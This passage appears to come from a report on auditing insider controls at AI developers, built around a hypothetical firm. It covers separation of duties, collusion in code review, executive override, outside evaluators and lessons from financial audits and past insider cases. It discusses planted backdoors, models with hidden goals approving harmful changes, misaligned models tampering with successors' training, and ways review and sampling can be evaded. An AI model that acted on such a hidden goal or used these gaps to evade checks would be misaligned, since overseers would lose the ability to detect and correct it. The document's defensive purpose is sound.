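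Indirect pairs are harder to see. Suppose an administrator has no permission to approve changes but can create accounts and make them reviewers. The repository compares account names, so it would treat the administrator's two accounts as two people. The auditor should therefore count this administrator as holding both duties, even if no second account exists yet.

The auditor can find such cases systematically by treating access as a network of links. Each person is linked to an account, the account to a group, and the group to its rights. Someone who can create an account, reset its password or edit a program that runs under a service account is also linked to everything that account can do. A short program starts with each person and follows every link until it finds no new duties. Suppose a direct search at Larkfield finds 14 people with forbidden pairs and the network search finds 33.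 The extra 19 are the 16 administrators outside the approved roles and three engineers who can edit a program with access to the evaluation scores.

Larkfield could close the administrators' route by requiring a second administrator's approval for every new account and giving reviewer status only to accounts linked to a distinct HR record. But HR records can be wrong. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale warns that people might seek jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

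A list of current access rights also misses conflicting duties that one person held at different times. An engineer who moves from data filtering to evaluation could test a model trained on their own filter's output, even if they gave up their old access when they moved. For each audited model, the auditor should list everyone who performed each duty at any point and check whether anyone appears under more than one duty.

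### How much random assignment helps against collusion

If authors choose their own reviewers, an author and one complicit reviewer can plant a backdoor, even if the other 99 reviewers are honest. Larkfield could instead have the system pick each reviewer at random, which would give the complicit reviewer a 1% chance of being picked in each draw.

That 1% applies only to a single draw. Reviewers go on holiday or say they don't understand the code, so every such system allows reassignment. The chance of picking the accomplice at least once in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 39% for 50 draws. The chance rises much faster if only a few people are qualified to review a particular kind of change, as may be true of reward code.

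| Number of draws | One accomplice among 100 reviewers | One accomplice among five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | Almost certain |

Many repositories show only who finally approved a change, so a change that took 50 draws looks the same as one that took one. Larkfield should log every draw, who asked for a new one and why, and should count a change that an author withdraws and resubmits as the same change. This would make it easy to spot an engineer with 50 reassignments in a year when most colleagues have two or three. Larkfield could also allow one reassignment per change and require someone outside the team to approve any more, which would keep the accomplice's chance of being drawn at about 2%.

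These figures cover only reassignments that happen before a reviewer reads the change. If honest reviewers miss 10% of the harmful changes they read, a harmful change is about ten times as likely to get past an honest reviewer on the first attempt as it is to reach the accomplice. Random assignment therefore adds little if reviewers are inattentive.

For the most sensitive changes, Larkfield could draw two reviewers, so one accomplice would never be enough. With two accomplices among the 100, the chance of drawing both is 1 in 4,950, and the chance of doing so at least once in 50 draws is about 1%. If 2,000 of the year's 50,000 changes needed a second review of half an hour, those reviews would take 1,000 hours, which seems a small amount of time for protecting filters, reward code and checkpoint tools.

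The auditor can also check afterwards whether reviewers were really assigned at random. Larkfield's 500 authors submit an average of 100 changes each per year, so with 100 reviewers, any given reviewer should get about one change a year from any given author. If every author submitted exactly 100, chance would give some reviewer eight or more changes from the same author in a year only about once every two years. If a reviewer approved 40 of one author's changes in a year, that would therefore need an explanation. Usually the two will work on the same project and find the arrangement convenient, but that would still mean the assignment wasn't random.

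### Executives can change what counts as authorised

A chief executive may have no account in the training repository, in which case a search of account data would find nothing. Executives have power because they appoint and dismiss the people who hold the six duties, grant exceptions and set the rules. Their power to set the rules is the hardest for an auditor to deal with, because the company's own rules define which changes are unauthorised. An executive could relax a rule before making a change that would have broken it, and compliance tests would then find no deviation.

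The auditor should therefore treat the approval rules as part of the pipeline. Larkfield would keep every version of them, require the board committee to agree to any relaxation, and tell the auditor about it the same day. The auditor would also get a list of every exception, showing who granted it and which project benefited, and should look more closely at any executive who grants exceptions mostly to their own project.

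Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives warrant particular scrutiny. A sudden jump in capabilities, they write, could tempt or pressure a chief executive to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty, then use it to run influence operations or serve personal interests. They cite several corporate scandals as warnings about unaccountable power. The law may not be much of a deterrent, because as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. That uncertainty would probably help an executive most, because executives can often decide who has legitimate access.

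Auditors have good reason to test executive override separately, because a chief executive may be able to weaken several controls at once, while an engineer has to get past each one. Ranking leaders first is still open to reasonable objections. A large developer has only a few executives, journalists and investors watch them closely, and most would need engineers to carry out the change, so a disgruntled engineer seems the more likely culprit.

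### Which safeguards survive a leader who controls the budget

The usual safeguards against executive override are a board committee, having an outside party hold keys or logs, protection for whistleblowers, and stationing outsiders inside the company. All of these cost money, and the executive they are meant to restrain often controls the budget.

A board committee, such as the one the White House Accord asks for, can restrain an executive only if that executive can't remove its members or refuse to pay for the advice it seeks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary filing that the company may still change, shows how complicated the first condition can be. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1%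 of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. The chief executive is also a director, and the president chairs the board.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the co-founders would direct that share, so the chief executive would need at least three of the other six to agree. The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as a governance body more than a safety body. This suggests that the structure limits a single executive better than it limits the founders as a group. An auditor would want the committee that receives the findings to consist only of directors elected by the trust, and would check whether those directors understand training well enough to question what they hear.

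Sarbanes-Oxley requires a listed company to pay for the auditor and any advisers that its audit committee hires, in the amount the committee decides. A developer could write the same right to funding into the charter of its safety committee. Without it, an executive could leave the committee in place but deny it the money to hire anyone to investigate.

An executive who cuts the budget for an outside custodian can stop it from receiving new log hashes but can't take back the ones it already holds. Larkfield could also set its servers to load a released model only if both the company and an outside custodian have signed the checkpoint, though an executive might still order staff to remove that requirement. Larkfield should pay the custodian several years in advance, and the contract should require the custodian to tell the board committee and the auditor if the service stops. These terms would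 make it much harder for an executive to override the control secretly, though the executive could still do so openly.

Whistleblowing is a control because most executives need other people to carry out their orders. Suppose five employees see an improper order, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If better protection for whistleblowers raises each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report rises to 83%. These figures assume that the five decide independently. In practice, an executive would choose people likely to keep quiet, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that the order is acceptable.

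Legal protection for employees who report problems is patchy. Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit committees to provide an anonymous channel for accounting concerns, but a secret change to reward code is not obviously an accounting concern. California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who noticed a weakened data filter.

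An anonymous channel offers little anonymity when only five people knew about an executive's order. Reports should therefore go to someone the executive can't dismiss, and protection should cover everyone who knew, since the executive may punish the wrong person. The auditor can submit a test report to see who reads it and how long it takes to reach the committee. The auditor can also check what happened to the careers of people who made earlier reports, but may find it difficult to tell whether any harm was retaliation, since an executive who controls the budget can include a whistleblower in redundancies a year later.

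### What outsiders inside the company can report

Embedded outsiders don't depend on the executive for promotion, and they may hear about exceptions granted informally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Like Brundage and colleagues, it traces many risks to the procedures and controls around a model. Apollo is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument applies especially to override of controls.

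METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most detailed public example. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. A company would probably have lawyers run any investigation of an executive, so the findings could be privileged and METR might not see them.

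Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need permission to publish, which makes that tier unsuitable for an audit of executives. NDTV relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one source said Anthropic had since become more open.

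METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early indication of how these terms work. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The assessment concerned how much AI was accelerating research, and nothing in METR's account of the redactions suggests that Anthropic was hiding misconduct. In a control audit, it would be hard for a developer to claim that an executive's exception was itself a trade secret, but details of the resulting change to training probably would be one, so readers might learn that an override took place but not what it did.

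METR is funded by donations, which makes it fairly independent of developers' budgets, but AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), and a company can end that access. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several developers, that its need for good working relationships influenced the process. It offered companies a silent exit option, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but the same caution could benefit an executive who never asked for it.

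Accenture has more at stake financially. Anthropic expects each of the two companies to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators exclude shareholders and anyone financially or operationally dependent. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers responsible for a billion-dollar investment could still feel the pressure. Larkfield could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed term and allowing the evaluator to say publicly if access ends early.

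None of these safeguards would reliably stop a leader who controls both the budget and the board. Outside custody of records and a donor-funded evaluator would be the hardest to disable, because the leader doesn't control records already held outside the company or salaries paid by someone else.

### How much of the code AI writes

AI agents now write much of the code that these controls are meant to protect. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang puts Claude's share of contributions above 90% but gives no source. Banerjee and Aarne cite older statements from Microsoft and Google that suggest AI wrote 25% to 30% of new code.

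These figures count different things, and the companies' own figures are hard for outsiders to check. They also don't show how much of the AI-written code could affect training or how much of it a person read before it took effect, which an auditor most needs to know. If agents wrote 80% of Larkfield's 50,000 changes, the auditor would ask who approved each of those 40,000 changes.

Besides writing code, Claude conducts research, designs experiments, evaluates new models and performs safety audits at Anthropic, according to Zhang. If copies of one model wrote training code and evaluated the result, that model would hold two duties that no one person may combine under the rules in the table.

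### When one model writes, reviews and monitors

Larkfield might use one copy of a model to write code, a second to review it and a third to monitor the other two. The logs would show three separate accounts, but the copies have the same weights, so they are likely to share blind spots and any backdoor in the model.

Suppose the reviewer and the monitor each miss one harmful change in ten. One in 100 gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they miss the same changes. If the model has a hidden goal, both may let through every change that serves it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that without safeguards, a misaligned model would probably have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. CBS News reports that Anthropic's filing describes flaws passed from one model to the next as potentially "difficult to detect or remediate".

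The auditor should therefore list each model as one person in the duties table, however many accounts its copies use. Two models that descend from the same base should also count as one person, because subliminal learning can pass traits between them. The lineage record will show which models share a base.

Larkfield has three main ways to keep an agent from acting alone. Each works differently against mistakes, a hidden goal in the model, and an employee who misuses the agent.

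| Control | Mistake by the agent | Hidden goal in the model | Employee misusing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Works if reviewers have time to read the change | Depends on whether the reviewer understands it | Works only if the approver did not direct the agent |
| Reviewer from a different model family | Fast, and useful at high volume | Much better than a copy of the same model | May notice a harmful change, but not who wanted it |
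| Restricted permissions | Limit the damage without finding the fault | Stop the agent from approving or releasing its own work | Help if the agent has no more rights than the employee |

Human approval provides the clearest separation, because a person doesn't share the model's training. But an engineer who tells an agent what to write and then approves the result acts alone, even though the log shows two names. Larkfield should record the person who directed the agent as a co-author and have the repository reject that person's approval. The auditor can test the rejection with a harmless change. Reviewers also need enough time. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that reviewers can struggle to assess an agent's actions quickly enough to prevent harm.

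An AI reviewer from another developer is unlikely to share a backdoor that an insider planted in Larkfield's own model. But the two models may have learned from much of the same public text, so they may miss some of the same faults. The auditor can test for this by planting faults and counting how many both models miss. If each model misses ten of 100 planted faults and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about one. If both miss six, the second reviewer adds much less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

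Sending Larkfield's training code to another developer's model on that developer's servers would also expose the code to a competitor. Larkfield could instead run a model with published weights on its own machines. The auditor would compare the hash of those weights with the published hash, and check that nobody who writes training code can change the reviewer's instructions.

Restricted permissions don't depend on anyone's judgement, so they work equally well at night and during a rush to release. An AI agent could be allowed to propose changes but not to merge them, start official runs, alter evaluations or delete logs. But these limits don't show whether a proposal is good, and after OpenAI's July incident, auditors shouldn't assume the limits hold without testing them.

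If Larkfield had to start with one of the three, it should choose restricted permissions, because requiring approval achieves little if an agent can proceed without it. Changes to an audited run would still need a person's approval, and the reviewer from another model family could help that person decide what to check most closely.

Agents also weaken whistleblowing as a defence against executives. An executive's order that once passed through five engineers might now go to an agent, with only one engineer noticing the result. If each engineer has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report falls from 83% to 30%. Larkfield should therefore log the instructions that people, including executives, give to agents with pipeline access, and send copies to the outside custodian. It should also apply the co-author rule to everyone, so that a chief executive who directs an agent still needs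 approval from a reviewer the system chooses.

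## What audited controls have done against insiders in other fields

Control audits of AI training are too new to have a track record, but auditors have tested the financial controls of large American companies since 2004. A lottery association, an intelligence agency and a company that vouched for websites have also relied on certified or two-person controls, with mixed results. These cases offer more evidence about honest errors than about fraud, and very little about whether an audit deters a determined insider.

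### What happens to errors when nobody audits the controls

US law exempts smaller companies from the outside attestation under Sarbanes-Oxley, so researchers can compare companies with and without it. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated the costs of the exemption, which were $719 million in weaker operating performance at companies that left their control problems unfixed and $935 million in market value declines that were delayed because the companies had not disclosed those problems. Much of the $935 million was probably a transfer from investors who sold late to those who sold early. The $719 million is therefore the better figure to compare with the fees, and it is nearly twice as large.

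Both costs come from companies that wrongly reported effective controls. According to freewritings.law (2018), the researchers estimated that these made up about 9.3% of the exempt companies that claimed effective controls. They had to estimate the share because nobody had audited the controls.

In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from audits of their internal controls. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared how companies under the threshold changed after the exemption with how companies just over it changed. The newly exempt companies showed no increase in material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals (unusual accounting adjustments that may be a sign of manipulation). The number of material weaknesses is a doubtful measure because it could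 stay flat if auditors had stopped looking for them. The number of misstatements is a better measure, though it includes only those that somebody later found.

McCallen and colleagues also found that exempt companies rarely paid for a control audit voluntarily. Control audits of AI developers are still mostly voluntary, so a developer that expects no benefit from an audit will probably not buy a demanding one.

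*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 companies exempt from an audit of their internal controls, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 companies that had to have the audit (59%). Chance could easily produce a gap this large in such a small sample, and the GAO warns against generalising from it. The GAO also found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption.

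Better evidence may come if the SEC adopts its pending proposal to exempt most listed companies. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, those companies account for only about 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares.

### Auditors often miss weaknesses, and disclosing them is expensive

Auditors miss many control weaknesses even when they test for them. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had control weaknesses when they published false figures, which they later corrected. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The proportion that reported weaknesses fell over the period studied.

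The sample includes only weaknesses that ended in a correction, so it doesn't show that auditors miss two-thirds of all weaknesses. The corrections include both errors and fraud. Worryingly, companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were larger, needed to raise money, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditor more for other work. The last finding is a reason to object when an AI developer hires a business partner as its evaluator.

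Companies may also have been acting rationally when they did not report weaknesses in their controls. Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu on a study of 659 companies that corrected their accounts, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News. Companies that had warned investors were 5 to 10% more likely to face class actions, about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC, and 15 to 26% more likely to lose top managers, according to a press release from the American Accounting Association. These companies may have had worse problems to begin with, which would account for part of the difference.

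An AI developer would face a similar incentive. If Larkfield discloses a material weakness and other developers disclose none, customers may think Larkfield is more careless than its competitors.

### Whether reported weaknesses predict fraud

Before 2015 there was little direct evidence that weak controls lead to more fraud by senior managers. Sceptics pointed out that such managers can override their company's controls. One earlier study had linked weak controls to unreliable accounts but attributed the link to errors rather than deliberate manipulation.

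In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) tested whether fraud was more likely to come to light at companies whose auditors had reported weak controls. The figures here are from the paper's 2015 working version and may differ slightly from the published ones. The researchers collected 14,093 annual auditor opinions on companies' controls, for fiscal years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. In 1,488 of these, the auditor reported at least one material weakness. The researchers then looked for frauds that came to light in the three years after each opinion, counting those that led to a settled class action over false accounts or to enforcement action by the SEC or the Department of Justice alleging intent. They found 127, and more than 90% of the cases named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

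A company with a material weakness was 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud revealed; the average rate was 1.60%. The researchers also paired 1,406 opinions that reported a weakness with 1,406 clean ones from similar companies. Fraud later emerged after 2.49% of the first group (about 35 cases) and 0.92% of the second (about 13).

A reported weakness is therefore a real but unreliable warning of fraud. More than 97% of the adverse opinions were not followed by a revealed fraud within three years. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) notes that auditors had reported a weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds.

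Donelson and colleagues found that the kind of weakness mattered more than the number. They separated company-wide weaknesses, such as incompetent accounting staff or an inadequate internal audit function, from weaknesses confined to one account or process. Only the company-wide ones predicted fraud. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, and the weakness was in the same area as the fraud in only five of those cases.

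This suggests that an AI developer's auditor who is worried about executives should look beyond individual datasets and repositories. Suppose Larkfield's auditor finds that one data filter lacks a second approver, and also that the chief executive can dismiss the head of internal audit. The missing approver matters if a lone engineer might exploit the filter, but the chief executive's power over internal audit looks more serious for fraud by executives. The result may not apply to junior staff at all, since nearly every fraud in the study involved a chief executive or finance chief.

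Selection is the main difficulty with this research. Researchers can count only the frauds that came to light, and a published weakness might attract the lawyers and regulators who then find one. In that case, weak controls would be associated with more detection, not more fraud. Donelson and colleagues read the legal complaints and found that only three of the 36 mentioned the weakness. They also allowed for extra work by auditors in the following year, and the association remained. They then used a score built from signs of manipulation in the accounts, which doesn't depend on anyone being caught. It averaged 1.41 at companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at the matched companies. These checks make the detection explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a regulator can act on a weakness and never mention it.

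Their results also cast doubt on follow-up audits. In 18 of 35 cases, the company received a clean opinion after the weakness and before the fraud emerged. Those frauds took longer to emerge than the others. The researchers don't know how to interpret this, but suggest that managers may have done just enough to satisfy the auditor. Larkfield's auditor should therefore retest a repaired control by trying to defeat it, rather than accept a revised policy as proof.

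The study can show that weak controls and fraud go together, but not that auditing the controls prevented any fraud, because every company in the study had its controls audited.

### How fraud investigators' cases came to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15% and review by managers 13%. External auditors were the first to detect only about 2%, although they audited the accounts of 83% of the victims and the financial controls of 72%.

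Investigators named a lack of controls as the main weakness in 33% of fraud cases and override of existing controls in 19%. Override's share was about the same (19 or 20%) whether the perpetrator was an ordinary employee, a manager, or an owner or executive. The median loss varied much more with rank, from $50,000 when an employee committed the fraud to $475,000 when an owner or executive did.

ACFE also compares victims that had a particular control with victims that didn't.

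| Control | Share of victims that had it | Median loss with it / without it | Median months to detection with it / without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 |
| Active monitoring of data | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 |
| Hotline for reports | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 |
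| External audit of financial controls | 72% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 16 |

The surprise audits look more effective than the scheduled external ones, which makes sense because an insider can't prepare for an audit nobody has announced. But the table compares different organisations, and a company that arranges surprise audits probably takes fraud seriously in other ways. The table doesn't separate the effects of those other measures from the effect of the audits.

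The data come from cases that fraud examiners investigated and then chose to report, so they exclude undiscovered frauds. Tips exposed 43% of these cases, but that doesn't mean they catch 43% of all frauds. The survey has no comparison group of companies without fraud, so the fact that 72% of the victims had control audits doesn't show that such audits fail. External auditors may also have deterred people who would otherwise have stolen, which the survey couldn't record.

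Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Vendors notice unpaid invoices and customers notice payments that the company never credited, but neither would notice a backdoor that had never been triggered. An AI developer such as Larkfield would therefore have to rely much more on its own staff, so a working reporting channel is more valuable to it than to an ordinary company.

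Compulsory holidays are less useful to AI developers than they seem. They expose an embezzler who has to keep adjusting the books, because whoever fills in sees accounts that don't balance. An engineer who has planted a backdoor in a finished checkpoint has nothing to keep adjusting, so taking time off wouldn't expose it.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery machines

Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa-based body that runs games for state lotteries. He wrote software for the computers that drew the winning numbers, and added code that made the draw predictable on three dates a year if the weekday and hour also matched. Otherwise the machines behaved normally. Between 2005 and 2011 he used this code to fix draws in five states.

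An outside firm had examined the machines, but investigators said in 2016 that the code was added after that examination. If so, the firm's certificate was accurate when issued but soon no longer applied to the program on the machines. Someone other than Tipton could have caught the change by comparing the installed program with the certified one. Testing the output would have been much less useful, because a tester who picked a day at random had less than a 1% chance (3 in 365) of choosing one of the three dates, and also needed the right weekday and hour. Reading the code would have worked better, because there is no good reason for a program that draws random numbers to treat three dates differently.

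A prize claim led investigators to Tipton. In December 2010 he bought a ticket worth $16.5 million, and about a year later a lawyer tried to claim the money for a trust in Belize. Iowa refused to pay an anonymous winner, and the claim was withdrawn. In 2014 investigators released shop video of the man who had bought the ticket, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. Only after that did investigators find the code, through a forensic examination of a machine from an earlier Wisconsin draw. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to up to 25 years.

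No control on the machines had caught him in about nine years. He was found because a lottery pays a named person in public, so he had to come forward to benefit. Someone who benefits from an altered model might never have to come forward. The case also shows the value of keeping old equipment, because Wisconsin still had a machine to examine. Larkfield should likewise keep its checkpoints, training code and run records for years after it withdraws a model.

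### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator rights at the National Security Agency, copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists. The agency's director soon announced a two-person rule for administrators, and the agency began Secure the Net, a programme of about 40 security measures. No outside body had certified these measures. The Defense Department's inspector general audited seven of them and reported in August 2016. A redacted version of the report became public in 2017 after The New York Times sued.

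The agency had introduced two-person controls over its data centres and machine rooms, but the inspector general found that staff did not consistently lock the server racks, so someone who had got into the room might reach equipment that the rule was meant to protect. The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to move data between systems, and it had not fully introduced the technology for monitoring what privileged users did. It couldn't document how many privileged users it had started with, so nobody could measure a reduction.

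Snowden exposed the original failure by going public, but it took an audit to expose the gaps in the agency's remedy. Three years after the leak, inspectors compared an announced rule with actual rooms, locks and lists of users, and found that the agency had done only part of what it had promised, even though it had strong reason to take insiders seriously. This is the clearest example here of an audit doing what its advocates hope for. An AI developer's announcement of two-party control over its weights deserves at least as much scepticism.

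The audit couldn't show whether the completed measures would have stopped another Snowden. In the same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked at the agency, for taking classified material home. Prosecutors said he had been doing so for about two decades. Both men took documents, and the remedies focused on theft. A two-person rule for entering a machine room, for example, would not stop an engineer from changing a training dataset from a desk.

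### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of such authorities, and at the time any of them could issue one for any site. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar against a European standard for certificate authorities.

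In the summer of 2011 an outside intruder broke in, gained the powers of an insider, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the servers that issued certificates all belonged to one Windows network domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were kept on the same servers.

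DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, cancelled the false certificates it could find and told the public nothing. It missed the one for Google because its records no longer listed every certificate it had issued. In late August an Iranian user reported that Chrome was rejecting a certificate for Google. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

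The audit had not prevented any of this, and the industry's most important response was to depend less on audits. Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to include it. The log is a tree of hashes that the operator can only add to, and anyone can verify that today's version still contains everything in yesterday's. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that lack such promises. An intruder can still issue a false certificate, but for it to work in Chrome they have to publish it where the site's owner can see it.

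The logs soon exposed certificates issued by insiders as well. In September 2015 they showed a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested, issued by a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec. Symantec said employees had created it during testing, and dismissed them. Its own review found 23 such test certificates. Google then found more in the public logs within minutes, and a wider search by Symantec found another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec's authorities had passed regular audits. The incident looks like carelessness, but a malicious employee could have issued the same certificates.

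A developer could publish the hashes of its released checkpoints in a similar log. Customers could then confirm that they were all using the same model, and it would be much harder to secretly swap the model after release. The log would not reveal a backdoor, because nobody inside or outside Larkfield knows what its weights ought to be. Certificate logs work only if someone outside the certificate authority knows which certificates should be there. Google knows which certificates it has requested, just as a bank knows how much money is in a company's account.

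Engineers know which changes they approved, and data suppliers know which files they delivered. Larkfield could send each of them a monthly list of everything recorded under their name and ask them to report anything they don't recognise. If they read the lists, a reviewer could spot approvals that a colleague had made from their account, and a supplier could spot 250 documents that a colleague had slipped into its delivery. The lists wouldn't expose two colluding engineers, because they would confirm each other's entries.

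## How much to test, how to grade the findings and what the opinion may say

A financial auditor may judge a control that staff perform thousands of times a year from about 60 examples. Each instance in which staff did not follow the control is a deviation. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations at which the auditor would still rely on the control. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may accept the control. If the sample contains two or more, the auditor may reject it.

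This works well enough for carelessness, which tends to recur. But an insider may need to get only one bad change into training, so the auditor also needs tests that can find a single exception.

### What a clean sample of 60 shows

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of Larkfield's 50,000 changes at random and finds a valid approval for each. If the deviation rate, meaning the share of all changes without a valid approval, were *p*, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 4.9%, which still allows about 2,400 unapproved changes. The chance that the sample includes one particular malicious change is 60 in 50,000, or 0.12%.

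| Changes sampled, with no deviations | Highest deviation rate at 95% confidence | Unreviewed changes this allows | Chance of drawing one particular change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 2,400 | 0.12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 | 6% |

The auditor would have to sample 47,500 changes to have a 95% chance of drawing that one. Larkfield's 50 emergency repairs make up 0.1% of its changes, so a random sample of 60 would miss all of them 94% of the time.

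The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the population, so large companies need little more testing than small ones, but the result can mislead readers. If Larkfield's output grew to 155,000 changes, a clean sample of 60 would still support the conclusion that fewer than 4.9% were unreviewed, but that could now mean up to about 7,500 changes.

The PCAOB can tolerate a deviation rate of a few percent because a payment with no recorded approval is often proper, so deviations usually outnumber the misstatements they cause. This reasoning does not hold for malicious insiders. Someone planting a backdoor avoids review because the change is harmful, so the deviation and the harm occur in the same change.

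The standard does limit the use of sampling. It tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of missing something. It also notes that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend mainly on separation of duties. The auditor learns more about those controls by trying to bypass them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are vaguer. Their procedure for secure development tells the auditor to check that the inventory of models is complete and then select a "representative sample", but doesn't give a number. If a developer has released only a few models, the auditor should examine all of them.

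### Matching every change to an approval

A script that checks all 50,000 changes for an approval would find all 50 exceptions, which removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample.

Testing every change with a script doesn't remove every risk. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can test every item and still miss a problem, because they chose the wrong test or failed to recognise what it showed. The auditor should therefore try the script on a copy of the log containing known faults, such as an approval dated after the merge or an author who approved their own change. The script also checks only recorded changes, so the auditor first has to establish that the records are complete.

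Matching every change to an approval shows that the changes were approved, but not how carefully they were reviewed, because an approval given in four seconds matches just as well as one that took an hour. To test how careful the reviews were, the auditor has to repeat some of them. The PCAOB ranks redoing a control as the strongest kind of evidence, ahead of reading documents, watching staff and asking them questions, and says that asking alone is never enough.

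The auditor could use the time that matching saves to examine three groups of changes: the 50 exceptions; the 2,000 or so changes to filters, reward code and checkpoint tools; and 60 changes drawn at random from the rest. The random group matters because an insider may learn which changes the auditor considers sensitive and hide an attack elsewhere. The auditor should also vary the selection from year to year.

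If Larkfield can't produce the records for a selected change, the auditor should normally count it as a deviation, since an insider might have deleted them to hide wrongdoing. The cause of each deviation matters as much as the number. A reminder may be enough for three engineers who forgot to request a review, but if one engineer deliberately bypassed it, the auditor has reason to examine all of that engineer's other changes.

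### Planting faults safely

Repeating old reviews shows little about how reviewers would handle an attack, because few, if any, of the changes they reviewed were attacks. Auditors can test this directly by planting faults for reviewers to catch.

The board committee, rather than management, should authorise the test in writing, because an executive who knew the dates could warn an accomplice. The authorisation should state how many faults the auditor will plant, in which systems, and who can stop the test. Before submitting each fault, the auditor should deposit its hash with an outside custodian. Otherwise an engineer caught planting a real backdoor could claim it was part of the test.

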